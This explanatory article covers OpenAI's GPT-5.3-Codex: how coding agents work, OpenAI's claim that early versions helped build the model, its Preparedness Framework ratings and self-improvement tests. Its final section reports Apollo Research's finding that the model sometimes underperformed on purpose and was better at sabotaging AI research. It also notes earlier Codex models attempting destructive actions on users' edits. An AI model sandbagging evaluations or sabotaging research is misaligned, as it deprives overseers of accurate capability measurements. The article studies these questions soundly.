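# GPT-5.3-Codex, the OpenAI model said to have helped build itself

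## Coding agents, how a model is built, and what OpenAI released

GPT-5.3-Codex is an AI model for software development that OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, released on February 5, 2026. It belongs to the Codex family of models, which write, run and fix code with little human help. OpenAI's announcement, *Introducing GPT‑5.3‑Codex* (2026), describes it as "our first model that was instrumental in creating itself". OpenAI said the Codex team had used early versions to debug the training, manage the deployment and diagnose test results. The significance of the claim depends on what such a model can do and which parts of building a model it can handle.

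### How a coding agent works

A large language model takes in text and generates more text. By itself it can propose a change to a program, but a person has to copy the change into the right file, run the program and report what happened. A coding agent is a language model connected to software that does this work instead. The software, which engineers call the harness, runs commands, edits files and returns the results to the model, for as many steps as the task needs.

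OpenAI uses the name "Codex" for both its coding models and its coding tools, which include a command-line program and a cloud service. In *Introducing GPT-5.2-Codex*, the programmer Simon Willison warns readers that the two are different. The name is also ambiguous in the February announcement, where OpenAI credits several pieces of work to "Codex" without stating which model was running.

In *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, the OpenAI engineer Michael Bolin (2026) follows one small task from start to finish. A user asks Codex to add an architecture diagram to a project's README, the file that introduces a project to newcomers. The harness sends the model a prompt that begins with general instructions, a list of available tools (including a shell for running commands), a description of the agent's permissions, and the name of the folder it is working in. The user's request comes last.

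The model's first reply contains some reasoning and a tool call, which is a structured request for the harness to take an action, in this case printing the README. The harness runs the command, appends the result to the prompt and sends the whole prompt back to the model. The next reply can then be an edit to the file. This loop repeats until the model replies with an ordinary message instead of a tool call, which returns control to the user. In Bolin's example, the user then complains that the diagram lacks a bike shed, and the loop starts again with everything so far still in the prompt.

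Fixing a bug works the same way, except that the agent can also check its work. It reads the code, makes an edit and runs the project's tests. If a test fails, the error message goes into the prompt, and the agent can use it to make the next edit. Agents became common in programming before other kinds of office work in large part because they can run tests to find out whether an edit worked, without needing a person to check.

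An agent that can run commands can also do damage. According to OpenAI's safety report for the model, the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), Codex therefore runs by default in a sandbox, a closed-off environment. There the agent has no network access and can change files only inside the current project. Users can loosen both limits.

### Tokens, context and effort

Models process text as tokens, which are numbers that each stand for an entry in the model's vocabulary, often a short word or part of one. The context window is the largest number of tokens a model can handle in one call, including the prompt and the reply. Agents fill it quickly because the harness resends the whole conversation at every step. If each step adds 1,000 tokens, the hundredth call carries 100,000 tokens, and the hundred calls together carry about 5 million. In general, n steps that each add k tokens carry a total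 of k × n(n+1)/2 tokens, which grows roughly with the square of n.

Bolin concedes that the data sent grows quadratically, but prompt caching keeps the growth in computation closer to linear. When the start of a new prompt exactly matches an earlier one, the server reuses the earlier computation. The need for an exact match makes caching easy to break. At one point, Codex listed some of its tools in an inconsistent order, which was enough to cause cache misses.

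Caching saves money but doesn't keep a long conversation within the context window. Codex does that through compaction, which replaces the conversation with a shorter version once it passes a set length. In an early version, the user typed a command and the model wrote a summary. Codex now compacts automatically, and part of the result is an encrypted item that only OpenAI's servers can read. Compaction always loses some information, so a very long task depends on keeping the right details.

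Reasoning effort is a setting for how long the model spends "thinking", or generating intermediate text, before it acts or answers. OpenAI introduced an xhigh (extra high) level in *Building more with GPT‑5.1‑Codex‑Max* (2025) for tasks where waiting is acceptable, but still recommended medium for most daily work. It ran every evaluation in the GPT-5.3-Codex announcement at xhigh, so the published scores describe the model at a slower and more expensive setting than many users would choose.

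### The stages of making a model

Large AI developers build models in roughly the same stages, though the stages overlap and later ones feed back into earlier ones.

**Research and code.** Researchers come up with ideas about data and training methods, test them in small experiments, and write the software for the full-scale run. They also gather the data. OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* lists public internet material, information from partner organisations, and material that users, human trainers and researchers provide or generate. A coding agent can write experiment code and data-processing scripts at this stage, but being good at that doesn't guarantee being good at deciding which experiments deserve scarce computing time.

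The **training run** is the long computation that adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output. It usually begins with predicting text and goes on to reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and is rewarded when it does well. The OpenAI system card gives an example of this second stage. Codex models had been more likely to attempt destructive actions when they encountered a user's edits, so OpenAI added a simulated user who made conflicting edits during training, and rewarded the model for leaving them alone. Hardware failures and bugs that corrupt the data can also disrupt a training run, and an agent can trace such faults by watching the logs. Engineers save copies of the unfinished model during the run. These copies, called checkpoints, are the "early versions" in OpenAI's claim.

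During evaluation, staff test the model's skills and check it for dangerous abilities. Much of the work is running the tests and working out whether a bad result comes from a weakness in the model or a broken test. An agent can do part of both tasks.

**Deployment.** Engineers load the finished model onto clusters of GPUs, the chips that do the arithmetic, and adapt the harness to it. OpenAI trained GPT-5.3-Codex on Nvidia's GB200 NVL72 systems and also runs it on them. At this stage an agent can look for faults in the harness, such as a broken cache, or add machines when traffic rises.

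**Monitoring after launch.** Engineers watch for slow responses, errors and misuse, and track how people use the model. An agent can sort through far more logs than a person could read. Engineers use the findings when they develop the next model.

So a coding agent could help at every stage of building a model, though an early version of a particular model could not help with every stage of its own development. No checkpoint exists until a training run is under way, so the ideas behind the run and the code that started it had to come from people or older models. When a checkpoint fixes a bug in the training software, the fix affects later versions but does not rewrite the checkpoint's own parameters. "Creating itself" is shorthand for the process OpenAI describes in the longer account further down its announcement, in which staff worked with earlier versions to improve the training and support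 the deployment of later ones.

The word "instrumental" also covers kinds of help that differ a lot in importance. Restarting a crashed job saves a few hours, while a better training method can change what the finished model can do.

### The Codex models up to February 2026

OpenAI launched the Codex command-line tool in April 2025 and a web version in May. The line of models leading to GPT-5.3-Codex began on September 15 with GPT-5-Codex, a version of the general-purpose GPT-5 trained further on real software engineering (OpenAI, *Introducing upgrades to Codex*, 2025). In testing, OpenAI saw it work alone for more than seven hours on large tasks, fixing test failures as it went.

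GPT-5.1-Codex followed in November, and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max replaced it about a week later, on November 19. This was the first model OpenAI had trained to work across several context windows through compaction, and the company reported tasks lasting more than 24 hours. Both durations are OpenAI's own observations of what the models could reach, so they are a poor guide to a typical session. OpenAI also said that 95% of its engineers used Codex every week, and that those engineers shipped roughly 70% more pull requests (proposed changes to shared code) than before they adopted it. These figures are evidence of heavy use but weaker evidence of faster progress, because pull requests vary in size and value, and the before-and-after comparison includes the effects of anything else that changed at the company in the meantime.

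OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.2‑Codex* (2025) came out on December 18. The new model handled large changes to existing code better, worked better on Windows, and was much better at cybersecurity tasks.

GPT-5.3-Codex arrived seven weeks after that. OpenAI said it combined the coding ability of GPT-5.2-Codex with the reasoning and professional knowledge of GPT-5.2, and ran 25% faster. Users could question and redirect it during a task without it losing context. OpenAI also promoted it for work other than programming, such as making slide decks and spreadsheets. Paid ChatGPT subscribers got it immediately, but developers who wanted to build it into their own products through OpenAI's programming interface had to wait. OpenAI gave examples of how the model had helped with its own development and said it had powerfully accelerated its teams, but published no overall figure for the time saved.

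### The Preparedness Framework

OpenAI has a formal standard for assessing AI that speeds up AI research. It is part of the Preparedness Framework, the company's policy for rating dangerous capabilities and deciding which safeguards they require. OpenAI first published the policy in December 2023, and the version in force when GPT-5.3-Codex came out was *Preparedness Framework* (2025), dated April 15, 2025. The policy covers only severe harm, which it defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars.

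OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has three "Tracked Categories", areas where the company regularly measures its models, and each has two thresholds, High and Critical. According to a shorter summary, *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), a High capability could amplify existing routes to severe harm, while a Critical one could open up unprecedented routes.

| Tracked category | High | Critical |
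|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical | Gives people with only basic training meaningful help in making a known threat | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the whole process of making a biological threat without human help |
| Cybersecurity | Removes bottlenecks to attacks at scale, for example by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems unaided, or plans and carries out new kinds of attack from a general goal |
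| AI self-improvement | Has the same effect as giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024 | Automates AI research fully, shown by a superhuman research agent or by a generation of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for months on end |

The Critical level of the last category is what people in the field call recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, which build better ones in turn. OpenAI worries that capabilities would then emerge too fast for its oversight methods to keep up.

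A model rated High needs adequate safeguards before release, and one rated Critical also needs them during development. OpenAI had not yet worked out what safeguards would suffice at Critical, so the 2025 version requires it to halt further development until it has. For cybersecurity, the requirements at High include protection against misuse by customers and, when OpenAI deploys the model widely inside the company, protection against the model acting against its developers' intentions. For AI self-improvement, the only specific requirement at High is tighter security controls. An internal Safety Advisory Group recommends what to do, OpenAI's leadership decides, and a committee of the board oversees the decisions.

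The framework also lists several "Research Categories", areas that OpenAI considers potentially dangerous but cannot yet measure well enough to track. One is long-range autonomy, a model's ability to carry out a long series of actions, even a cyberattack, without human direction. The entry for this category also requires a report on safeguards against misalignment, meaning behaviour that conflicts with what developers intend, for any model that is High or Critical in a tracked category.

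OpenAI treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High in the biological and chemical category and, as a precaution, in cybersecurity. It rated the model below High, its first threshold, in AI self-improvement. On the same day, it announced that the model had been instrumental in creating itself. Both statements can be true, because a model can be very useful for debugging a training run and still fall well short of giving every researcher the equivalent of a good research engineer. But each limits how strongly the other can be read, and the rating is more exact because it refers to a written definition, unlike the word "instrumental".

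Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI had begun to rewrite the framework because its models were approaching or reaching the Critical thresholds. OpenAI's models have since gone well past the February ratings. Astra was the first to meet the Critical threshold in cybersecurity, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* that September. GPT-6.2 Astra, which followed in November, is the first model OpenAI has released at High in AI self-improvement, according to the system card quoted in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026).

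## What early versions of the model did in its own development

OpenAI supported its claim that GPT-5.3-Codex was "instrumental in creating itself" with a few paragraphs of examples covering seven jobs. It said these were a selection, because Codex helps its teams in too many ways to list. It also said the recent gains built on research projects that had run for months or years across the company.

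The table shows which system OpenAI credits with each job, because "Codex" can also mean an older model or the tools around it.

| Job | System OpenAI credits | When |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring and debugging the training run | "Codex" | During training |
| Tracking patterns in training and building tools to compare the model with older ones | "Codex" | During training |
| Adapting the harness to the new model | "Codex" | Before release |
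| Finding context rendering bugs and the cause of low cache hit rates | "Codex" | Before release |
| Writing text classifiers and running them over test sessions | GPT-5.3-Codex | Alpha testing |
| Building data pipelines and charts for odd test results | GPT-5.3-Codex, then "Codex" for the summary | Alpha testing or soon after |
| Scaling GPU clusters and keeping response times steady | GPT-5.3-Codex | During the launch |

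### Debugging the training run

A large training run can occupy thousands of chips for weeks, so a fault that leaves even some of them idle is expensive. Engineers monitor the model's reward on its practice tasks, the speed of each machine and the errors in the logs.

If the average reward drops by a third overnight, the model may have got worse. The program that grades its answers may also have broken, or some of the sandboxes it practises in may have failed to start, so that it scores zero on tasks it never attempted. To find the cause, an engineer reads a sample of the failed attempts, looks for a machine or error message they share, checks which code changed the day before and reruns a few tasks. This work suits a coding agent because almost all of it is reading text and running commands.

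OpenAI's research team used Codex to monitor and debug the training run for this release. OpenAI did not describe any fault that Codex found, or say whether Codex could restart jobs and change settings or only report to the researchers.

OpenAI said Codex tracked patterns throughout training, analysed the quality of the model's interactions, proposed fixes, and built applications that showed researchers how the new model behaved differently from earlier ones. Such an application might give two models the same task and display the transcripts side by side, so that researchers could see, for instance, whether the newer one still overwrites a user's edits.

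Of the items on the list, the proposed fixes come closest to a model improving itself, because any that researchers accepted could have shaped later checkpoints. The comparison tools only give researchers information, and people still decide what to do with it. OpenAI did not say how many fixes its researchers accepted or what the proposals were about.

OpenAI researcher Karel D'Oosterlinck has described how he uses Codex to run quick experiments in parts of the company's code he doesn't know (quoted in Willison, 2026). He says Codex searches the relevant channels on Slack, the company's chat system, reads the discussions, fetches the experimental code that colleagues mention and picks out the useful changes. It writes up what it found, with links to the sources. Then it sets up the experiment and chooses many of the hyperparameters (settings such as how far each training step adjusts the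 model).

D'Oosterlinck chose the experiment, and he could check the notes by following the links. The hyperparameters are harder for him to check, since he says he couldn't have chosen them without much more effort. According to the title of his post, he spent $10,000 on this kind of automation. In the quoted passage, he does not say which model he used or whether any of the experiments contributed to GPT-5.3-Codex.

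### The harness and the cache

OpenAI's engineers used Codex to optimise and adapt the harness for GPT-5.3-Codex. A harness built for one model usually needs changes for the next. Bolin explains that the Codex harness has separate base instructions for each model. A new model may also use the harness's tools differently. Such changes are ordinary software engineering, and they can improve the product without changing the model's parameters.

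The engineers also noticed users running into strange behaviour and asked Codex to find out why. OpenAI described this on the day of the release, so the users must have been testers, its own staff or people using an older Codex model. Codex identified two kinds of problem.

The first was bugs in context rendering. OpenAI did not define the term, but it probably refers to the step that turns a stored conversation into the input the model receives. According to ByteByteGo's *How ChatGPT Optimizes its Agent Loop*, a newsletter article that draws on conversations with OpenAI engineers, the harness holds the conversation as a structured list of messages, tool calls and results, and OpenAI's servers convert the list into the model's input format and then into tokens. If a bug in the conversion dropped a test result, the model might run the test again or carry on as if the test had passed. The user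 would see the agent acting oddly but could not tell that the result had never reached the model.

Finding such a bug means ruling out every other layer of the system. OpenAI's *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* describes an earlier hunt for faults in Codex. To reduce the number of possible causes, the team first removed more than 60 feature flags (switches that turn parts of the software on or off) and moved its own staff onto the same setup as customers. Better feedback reports then let it trace a bad conversation to the exact hardware that had run the model. An agent can speed up the search, but it needs access to records like these, and building that access was a large part of the work.

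The other problem was low cache hit rates, meaning that the server too seldom reused its earlier computation. Consider an agent whose conversation grows by 2,000 tokens at every step. The first step sends 2,000 tokens, the second 4,000 and the fiftieth 100,000. Without a cache, the server processes all of them:

2,000 × (1 + 2 + … + 50) = 2,000 × 1,275 = 2,550,000 tokens

Only 100,000 of those tokens are new. A perfect cache lets the server process each one once, about a twenty-fifth of the total. (The saving in computing time is not exactly proportional, because the model still has to relate each new token to everything before it.)

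If the cache fails at every tenth step, the server has to process the full prompt at those five steps, which comes to 20,000 + 40,000 + 60,000 + 80,000 + 100,000 = 300,000 tokens. The other 45 steps add 90,000, for a total of 390,000, nearly four times the work with a perfect cache. But the share of all tokens that comes from the cache only falls from 96% to 85%, which could easily be mistaken for a small dip on a dashboard.

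A low cache hit rate is easy to miss because the agent still gives the right answers. When a bug listed Codex's tools in an inconsistent order, Codex kept completing its tasks but at a higher cost, according to ByteByteGo.

Several faults can cause cache misses. Switching models, changing the available tools or altering the sandbox settings mid-conversation can change the early part of the prompt. Bolin says the harness is designed to avoid this by appending a message about the change instead of editing the earlier text. Even when the early part is unchanged, a request can miss the cache because it went to a different machine from the one holding the earlier computation, or because that machine had deleted the computation to free memory. An investigator would therefore compare successive prompts token by token and, if they matched, check how the servers had routed and stored them, which an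 agent can do for thousands of conversations.

OpenAI did not say which of these causes Codex found, or how much the hit rate improved afterwards. The cause may not have been the tool-order bug, which Bolin traces to the first version of Codex's support for external tools.

ByteByteGo reports that by July 2026 the harness had switched to keeping one connection open and sending only the new items at each step, with the server rebuilding the conversation from what it had stored. This removes a lot of repeated uploading and conversion into tokens. Prompt caching is still necessary because the model works from the whole conversation.

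### Measuring the model on its testers

Before the release, OpenAI ran an alpha test with a limited group of users. One researcher wanted to know how much more work the new model was doing per turn (between a user's message and the agent's final reply) and how that affected productivity. GPT-5.3-Codex created several regex classifiers, ran them over all the session logs and wrote a report.

A regex classifier sorts messages by whether they match a regex (regular expression), which is a pattern that a program searches for in text. For example, it might count a user's message as positive if it contains "thanks" or "perfect", and as negative if it contains "undo that". The model's classifiers estimated how often the agent asked for clarification, how much progress it made in each session, and how often users responded well or badly. OpenAI did not publish the patterns.

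This is a reasonable way to get a quick answer from a large number of logs. It takes little compute, and a person can read the patterns to see what they count. But it is crude, since the pattern above would count "Thanks, but now the tests fail" as positive.

The report found that people were happier with the new model, which understood their intent better and made more progress per turn while asking fewer clarifying questions. Fewer questions could also mean that the model guessed more. Testers who knew they had a new model may have been more generous to it, and GPT-5.3-Codex had designed the measure of its own performance. Nothing suggests that this skewed the result, but OpenAI did not mention checking it against a few hundred sessions labeled by hand.

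OpenAI said the alpha test also produced many unusual and counter-intuitive results because the model was so different from its predecessors. A data scientist used GPT-5.3-Codex to build new data pipelines, which are programs that collect and reshape data for analysis, and to chart the results in more detail than the company's standard dashboards allowed. The data scientist then analysed the results with Codex, which summarised the main findings from thousands of data points in under three minutes.

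Those three minutes are the only working time OpenAI reported, and they cover only the summary. OpenAI did not say how long it took to build the pipelines or to do any checking by the data scientist. It also did not say what the strange results were, how the analysis explained them, or whether the team changed the model in response.

### Handling traffic at launch

During the launch, GPT-5.3-Codex helped OpenAI's engineers by scaling GPU clusters up and down with traffic and keeping response times stable. Scaling keeps users from waiting in a queue without leaving expensive chips idle. Cloud software has long done this with fixed rules, such as adding a machine when the queue passes a certain length. An agent could also investigate why traffic was rising, or notice that something other than the number of machines was slowing responses. OpenAI did not say whether the model did any of this,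 or whether an engineer had to approve its changes.

OpenAI ran a Super Bowl advertisement for Codex within days of the release. In Every's *Transcript* of a podcast recorded soon afterwards, Thibault Sottiaux, the head of Codex, recalls that there was a giant surge of traffic when the ad aired and that systems were under heavy load. He does not say what part the model played in handling the surge.

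### How much of this was the new model's work

Where OpenAI goes into detail, it credits GPT-5.3-Codex by name with the two analyses of test data and the scaling of the clusters. The analyses may not have changed the model, and the scaling didn't, because the model was already finished. OpenAI credits "Codex" instead with the work most likely to have changed the model, which was debugging the training run and proposing fixes.

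The opening of the announcement, by contrast, credits early versions of the model itself with the debugging. Both descriptions can be accurate if the researchers started with an older model, such as GPT-5.2-Codex, and switched to checkpoints of the new one once those became more useful. OpenAI did not confirm this, but it would be the natural way to work, since a checkpoint from early in a training run may well be worse than the last finished model. By the time a checkpoint is clearly better, less of the run is left for it to improve.

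OpenAI also didn't publish figures showing how much Codex helped. It gave no estimate of the hours saved or the share of the work Codex did. It reported no failures, though an agent that offers several wrong explanations for a bug before the right one wastes its users' time. It also made no comparison with development without the new model. The fairest comparison would be with a team using GPT-5.2-Codex, which OpenAI's engineers already had.

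Release dates don't show whether early versions of the model sped up its development. GPT-5.2-Codex came out 29 days after GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, and GPT-5.3-Codex came out 49 days after that. The longer interval isn't evidence of a slowdown, because it included the Christmas holidays and the two updates may have needed very different amounts of work.

### Whether the model "built itself"

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote around the time of the launch that it had been amazing to watch how much faster the company could ship GPT-5.3-Codex by using it, and that this was a sign of things to come. He was in a position to know, but he was also promoting a product and gave no figures. Shipping also involves much more than training, so a team that adapts its harness and fixes server problems faster will ship sooner even if the model is no better.

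Some journalists were less impressed. In Futurism's *OpenAI's Latest AI Was Created Using "Itself," Company Claims*, Frank Landymore wrote that this was "not quite" the long-awaited sign of recursive self-improvement. In his reading, the model had helped human programmers with some of their tasks, which he thought was perhaps impressive but far from models building new models on their own. PC Mag, in an article that APH Networks reposted in *OpenAI's Newest GPT Model Helped to Build Itself*, wrote that GPT-5.3-Codex was not the primary development tool but had suggested refinements throughout.

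Landymore is right about the phrase "creating itself". In OpenAI's examples, the engineers noticed the strange behaviour, the researcher asked the question about productivity, and the data scientist worked alongside the model. OpenAI gives no example of the model deciding what kind of model to build next.

The phrase "some of their tasks" could still understate how much the model helped. If a bug stops a training run, everyone who needs the next checkpoint has to wait, so an agent that finds the bug in an hour instead of a day saves each of them most of a day. A few such cases could matter more than thousands of lines of routine code. OpenAI's account is consistent with this but doesn't show that it happened.

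Figures for the share of code that AI writes don't settle the question either. LeadDev's *OpenAI says "there are easily 1,000x engineers now"* (2026) reported in March that Codex had generated over 90% of its own application's code. But the application is separate from the model, and a person can make most of a project's decisions without writing any of its code.

OpenAI's *Harness engineering* describes a team of engineers who broke large goals into smaller pieces, explained each task to Codex, let it propose the change and told it to review its own work. When Codex failed, they asked what capability it was missing and how to supply it, and rarely told it to try harder.

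People also remained responsible for the results. *How OpenAI Engineers use Codex to Tackle Big Projects with Rigor* (Nicholson, 2025), an account of two OpenAI engineers' methods, stresses that humans stay accountable for every line that ships. Sottiaux told Every that the most obvious bottleneck had become how fast people could verify that the work was correct, and that members of his team complained about having too much code to review. They had to review the code their own agents presented as well as the code their colleagues submitted. Any estimate of the time Codex saved would have to subtract the time spent on review.

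### What was new in February

Codex helped train OpenAI's models before GPT-5.3-Codex existed. In December 2025 Alexander Embiricos, who leads the Codex product, gave a long podcast interview for Lenny's Newsletter's *Why humans are AI's biggest bottleneck (and what's coming in 2026)*. According to TeamDay's unofficial summary, *OpenAI Codex Lead on Building Sora Android in 18 Days*, he said that Codex was "on-call" for its own training runs, a term engineers use for whoever must respond when a system breaks. The summary mentions that Codex wrote infrastructure code and reviewed code to catch mistakes in the configuration of a run.

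Catching configuration mistakes before a training run overlaps heavily with the first job on OpenAI's February list. Such a mistake can ruin a run just as a bug in the training code can, and catching it beforehand takes less work than debugging it later. So the idea that Codex helped make the next Codex was already about two months old when GPT-5.3-Codex was released, and OpenAI had been using Codex this way for even longer.

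Embiricos also acknowledged the agent's limits. TeamDay quotes him comparing Codex to a very smart intern who refuses to read Slack, and adds that it didn't check the company's monitoring service unless someone asked. In D'Oosterlinck's account from February, Codex reads through Slack channels before an experiment because he told it to. That looks like progress, but Embiricos wanted an agent that would take the initiative.

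In February, OpenAI claimed for the first time that early versions of a model had worked on that same model. Previously, a finished Codex model could help with its successor. Using early versions lets staff benefit from a better model before its training is over. The gain depends on how much better the early version is than the last released model and how much work remains when staff start using it, neither of which OpenAI reported.

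Sottiaux's podcast interview supports the broader claim about Codex more than the narrower one about checkpoints. His colleague Andrew Ambrosino said the research staff had adopted the Codex app when it was barely usable and now used it for everything. Sottiaux added that this included training the new model, which the transcript misprints as "O3 Codex", but he was talking about the app and did not say which model it ran. He said the heaviest users of Codex at OpenAI were the people building Codex and the models.

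He also said that several times a day, an automated Codex task picks a random file from the code, looks for a subtle bug and fixes it. Most of the bugs it finds lie dormant in code that the main product rarely runs. He gave a more specific example than any in the announcement: a recently found problem in constrained sampling, which forces a model's output into a required format.

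## OpenAI's tests of whether the model could do a research engineer's job

OpenAI's rating of GPT-5.3-Codex in AI self-improvement seems at odds with its praise for the model. The news site The Decoder quoted the company as saying its team was "blown away" by how much Codex had sped up its own development. But OpenAI wrote in the system card that the results of two tests, both built from its own engineering work, were enough to rule out a High rating. One of the tests measures almost exactly the kind of debugging that OpenAI credited to Codex in its announcement.

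### What the model would have had to match

A research engineer writes and runs the code for AI experiments and works out why failed experiments went wrong. OpenAI's system card defines the High threshold as equivalent to "a performant mid-career research engineer", while the Preparedness Framework's longer definition refers to the effect of having such an engineer as an assistant. OpenAI tested what the model can do, which fits the system card's definition. Testing for the effect described in the framework would require measuring how much more OpenAI's researchers get done with the model than without it.

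Mowshowitz, who reviewed the card soon after the release, said that this is a very demanding threshold. He argued that a company able to fully duplicate a mid-career research engineer in software would soon reach Critical.

OpenAI had used more tests for earlier models. The system card for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, from November 2025, lists five, along with an outside evaluation by METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI agents can do. A month later, OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5.2 System Card* (2025) listed four for GPT-5.2-Codex. For GPT-5.3-Codex, in February, OpenAI dropped two of these, MLE-bench and PaperBench. In MLE-bench, an agent enters data science competitions that involve training its own models, and in PaperBench it reproduces published AI research from scratch. OpenAI gave no reason for dropping them, and GPT-5.2-Codex had just set the company's record on PaperBench. The two remaining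 tests are closer to its engineers' daily work, but neither requires the model to train anything.

### Monorepo-Bench: reproducing a change to the code

For Monorepo-Bench, OpenAI had the model reproduce changes like those its engineers had made to a large internal monorepo, a single code repository that holds many projects.

Suppose an engineer once changed a data-loading program so that it skipped damaged files instead of crashing. Testers restore the code to how it was before the change and give the agent a written description of what the new version should do. The agent finds and edits the relevant files using command-line tools and Python. Unit tests (short programs that each check one piece of behaviour) then run the edited code. One might load a folder that contains a damaged file. The agent never sees the tests, so it can't write code just to pass them, and it succeeds only if they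 all pass. People write the descriptions, the tests and any hints.

GPT-5.3-Codex performed about as well as GPT-5.2-Codex and its general-purpose counterpart, GPT-5.2 Thinking. In December, OpenAI had used a very similar test, called OpenAI PRs, on which GPT-5.2-Codex and GPT-5.2 Thinking scored the same. So the specialised coding models had no clear lead over a general model on this kind of task.

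An advantage of this method is that a program does the grading, so the agent gets no credit for a confident explanation. But by the time the agent starts, a person has already decided that the change is worth making and described it, and much of a research engineer's skill goes into those decisions. The unit test also doesn't measure whether colleagues would find the code easy to read and maintain.

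Similar scores may also have hidden some progress. OpenAI dropped Monorepo-Bench that summer because it was becoming saturated, meaning that models were nearing the highest score the test could usefully measure. If that had already begun in February, a better model could have scored only slightly higher.

### OpenAI-Proof Q&A: finding out what went wrong

The other test consists of 20 problems that held up OpenAI's research and engineering. Each one delayed a major project by at least a day, and some affected the outcome of large training runs or product launches. The test is called OpenAI-Proof because each problem took a team at OpenAI more than a day to solve.

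OpenAI gives the model a sandbox with access to the code and to records from the original work, such as logs and experiment data. The model has to find and explain the root cause of faults such as unexpected drops in performance, odd training metrics and subtle bugs in the code. OpenAI counts only the model's first answer.

Suppose a model in training suddenly gets worse at long tasks. The logs show no errors, but two days earlier someone changed how the software shortens old conversations. To get credit, the model being tested would have to find that change and explain how it caused the drop. Once someone understood the cause, writing the fix might take a few minutes.

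GPT-5.3-Codex did slightly worse on this test than GPT-5.2-Codex. In the later system card for GPT-5.5, OpenAI puts its score at 5.8%.

That score is very low for a model that OpenAI had just praised for helping to debug a training run. The most likely explanation is that the problems are unusually hard. OpenAI chose them because each had held up a team for more than a day, so the test leaves out faults that an engineer or an agent can fix in an hour. Codex could have found dozens of those easier faults during the training run and still failed nearly all of the 20 problems in the test.

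### What 20 questions can show

Each of the 20 questions is worth 5 percentage points, so a single run without partial credit can only score a multiple of 5%. A score of 5.8% must therefore be an average over several runs or include partial credit. Seven correct answers in total over six runs, for example, would give 7 ÷ 120, or 5.8%. OpenAI did not say how many runs it made.

The test is too small to rank two models that score this close together. If each model tried every problem once, one would have to solve at least six problems that the other failed for the difference to be statistically significant by the usual standard, even if it also solved every problem the other did. That is a gap of at least 30 percentage points, and OpenAI described the difference between its two Codex models as slight. More runs would reduce the effect of luck on individual answers, but the result would still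 depend on which 20 problems OpenAI chose.

The low score is more informative than the gap. If the 20 questions were a random sample of such problems, one correct answer in a single run would be compatible with a true success rate of about 0.1% to 25%, and even at 25% the model would fail three out of four problems.

This result needs some caution because, when OpenAI reviewed the test in the summer of 2026, it found that some of the problems could not be solved under the test conditions, and it stopped using the test. OpenAI did not say how many problems were affected. Even if half of them were impossible, GPT-5.3-Codex would have solved only 11.6% of the rest.

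The model's scores are also hard to compare with a human's. OpenAI's staff solved these problems as a team, over more than a day, and could presumably run new experiments and ask whoever had written the code. OpenAI described no trial in which a mid-career engineer worked alone from the same files with one attempt at each answer. A high score would have been strong evidence that a model had reached the threshold, but a low score is much weaker evidence that it had not, because such an engineer might fail most of the problems too.

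OpenAI also didn't state what score on either test would have counted as High. In cybersecurity it had set thresholds for its tests, and it treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High because the model passed them all, even though it had no definitive proof. For self-improvement it made the stronger claim that it could rule High out, and outsiders had to trust its judgment of where the threshold was. The two published tests don't establish that claim by themselves, but it is probably right, because OpenAI's much stronger models later that year also fell short of High by its own measures.

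### Helping an engineer and replacing one

A model can do many parts of an engineer's job without being able to do all of it. In OpenAI's examples, people gave the model nearly all of its tasks, but an engineer also has to notice that something needs doing, plan the work and keep going when the first plan fails.

An agent can be a great help to a researcher even if it can't be left in charge of a job. If a job has ten steps and an agent gets each one right 90% of the time, the agent working alone will complete the job correctly in about 35% of its attempts (0.9¹⁰). A researcher who checks every step and repairs the failures will finish the job every time, while doing only about one step in ten by hand.

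Results for a later model support this explanation. The GPT-5.5 system card introduced a test made from 41 real bugs in OpenAI's research experiments, which had taken experienced researchers hours to days to fix. GPT-5.5 had a median score of 50.5% on this test, but on OpenAI-Proof Q&A it scored below GPT-5.3-Codex's 5.8%. Both tests are about debugging inside OpenAI, so most of the gap must come from the difficulty of the problems and the way OpenAI marked the answers. OpenAI also sorted the 41 bugs by roughly how long a researcher would have needed to fix them, and the model was less reliable on the ones that would have taken longer.

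Another part of the explanation is that neither test gives the model a user who can redirect it while it works. A researcher can reject the agent's first theory, mention a change that a colleague discussed and ask it to look again, whereas on OpenAI-Proof Q&A a wrong first theory is the final answer. When OpenAI analysed the 41 bugs by length, it counted any help that would unblock the user as a success, including a partial explanation, a standard much closer to how its researchers use Codex.

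This matters for the rating as well as the announcement, because the framework defines High by the effect of having an assistant, and people supervise their assistants. A model that fails when it works alone could still have a large effect on a team that works with it every day. But a very capable engineer needs little supervision. A researcher can give such an engineer a vague problem on Monday and expect a sound result by Thursday. If users have to check the agent's work every half hour, they lose some of the time it saves them. Tests of unaided work measure part of this difference between the agent and a very capable engineer, but only a study of OpenAI's own researchers could show the size of the net effect.

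### Whether the model could have underperformed on purpose

A more worrying possible explanation for a newer model's lower score is sandbagging, which means deliberately doing badly on a test, for example to avoid the restrictions that a high score would bring. Mowshowitz thought GPT-5.3-Codex's poor results here raised this possibility, because he considered the model clearly better overall than GPT-5.2-Codex. He called on OpenAI to find out why the newer model had failed problems that the older one had solved, especially in OpenAI-Proof Q&A.

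The suspicion was reasonable, because Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, found that GPT-5.3-Codex seldom deceived people but sometimes underperformed on purpose. It also found that the model was better at sabotaging AI research than earlier models.

Still, there is no direct evidence that sandbagging affected the self-improvement tests, and the drop can be explained without it. A difference of one answer can come from chance, and some of the questions were faulty. GPT-5.5 also scored lower than GPT-5.3-Codex on OpenAI-Proof Q&A but slightly higher on Monorepo-Bench, which suggests that Q&A scores at this level don't track ability very well.

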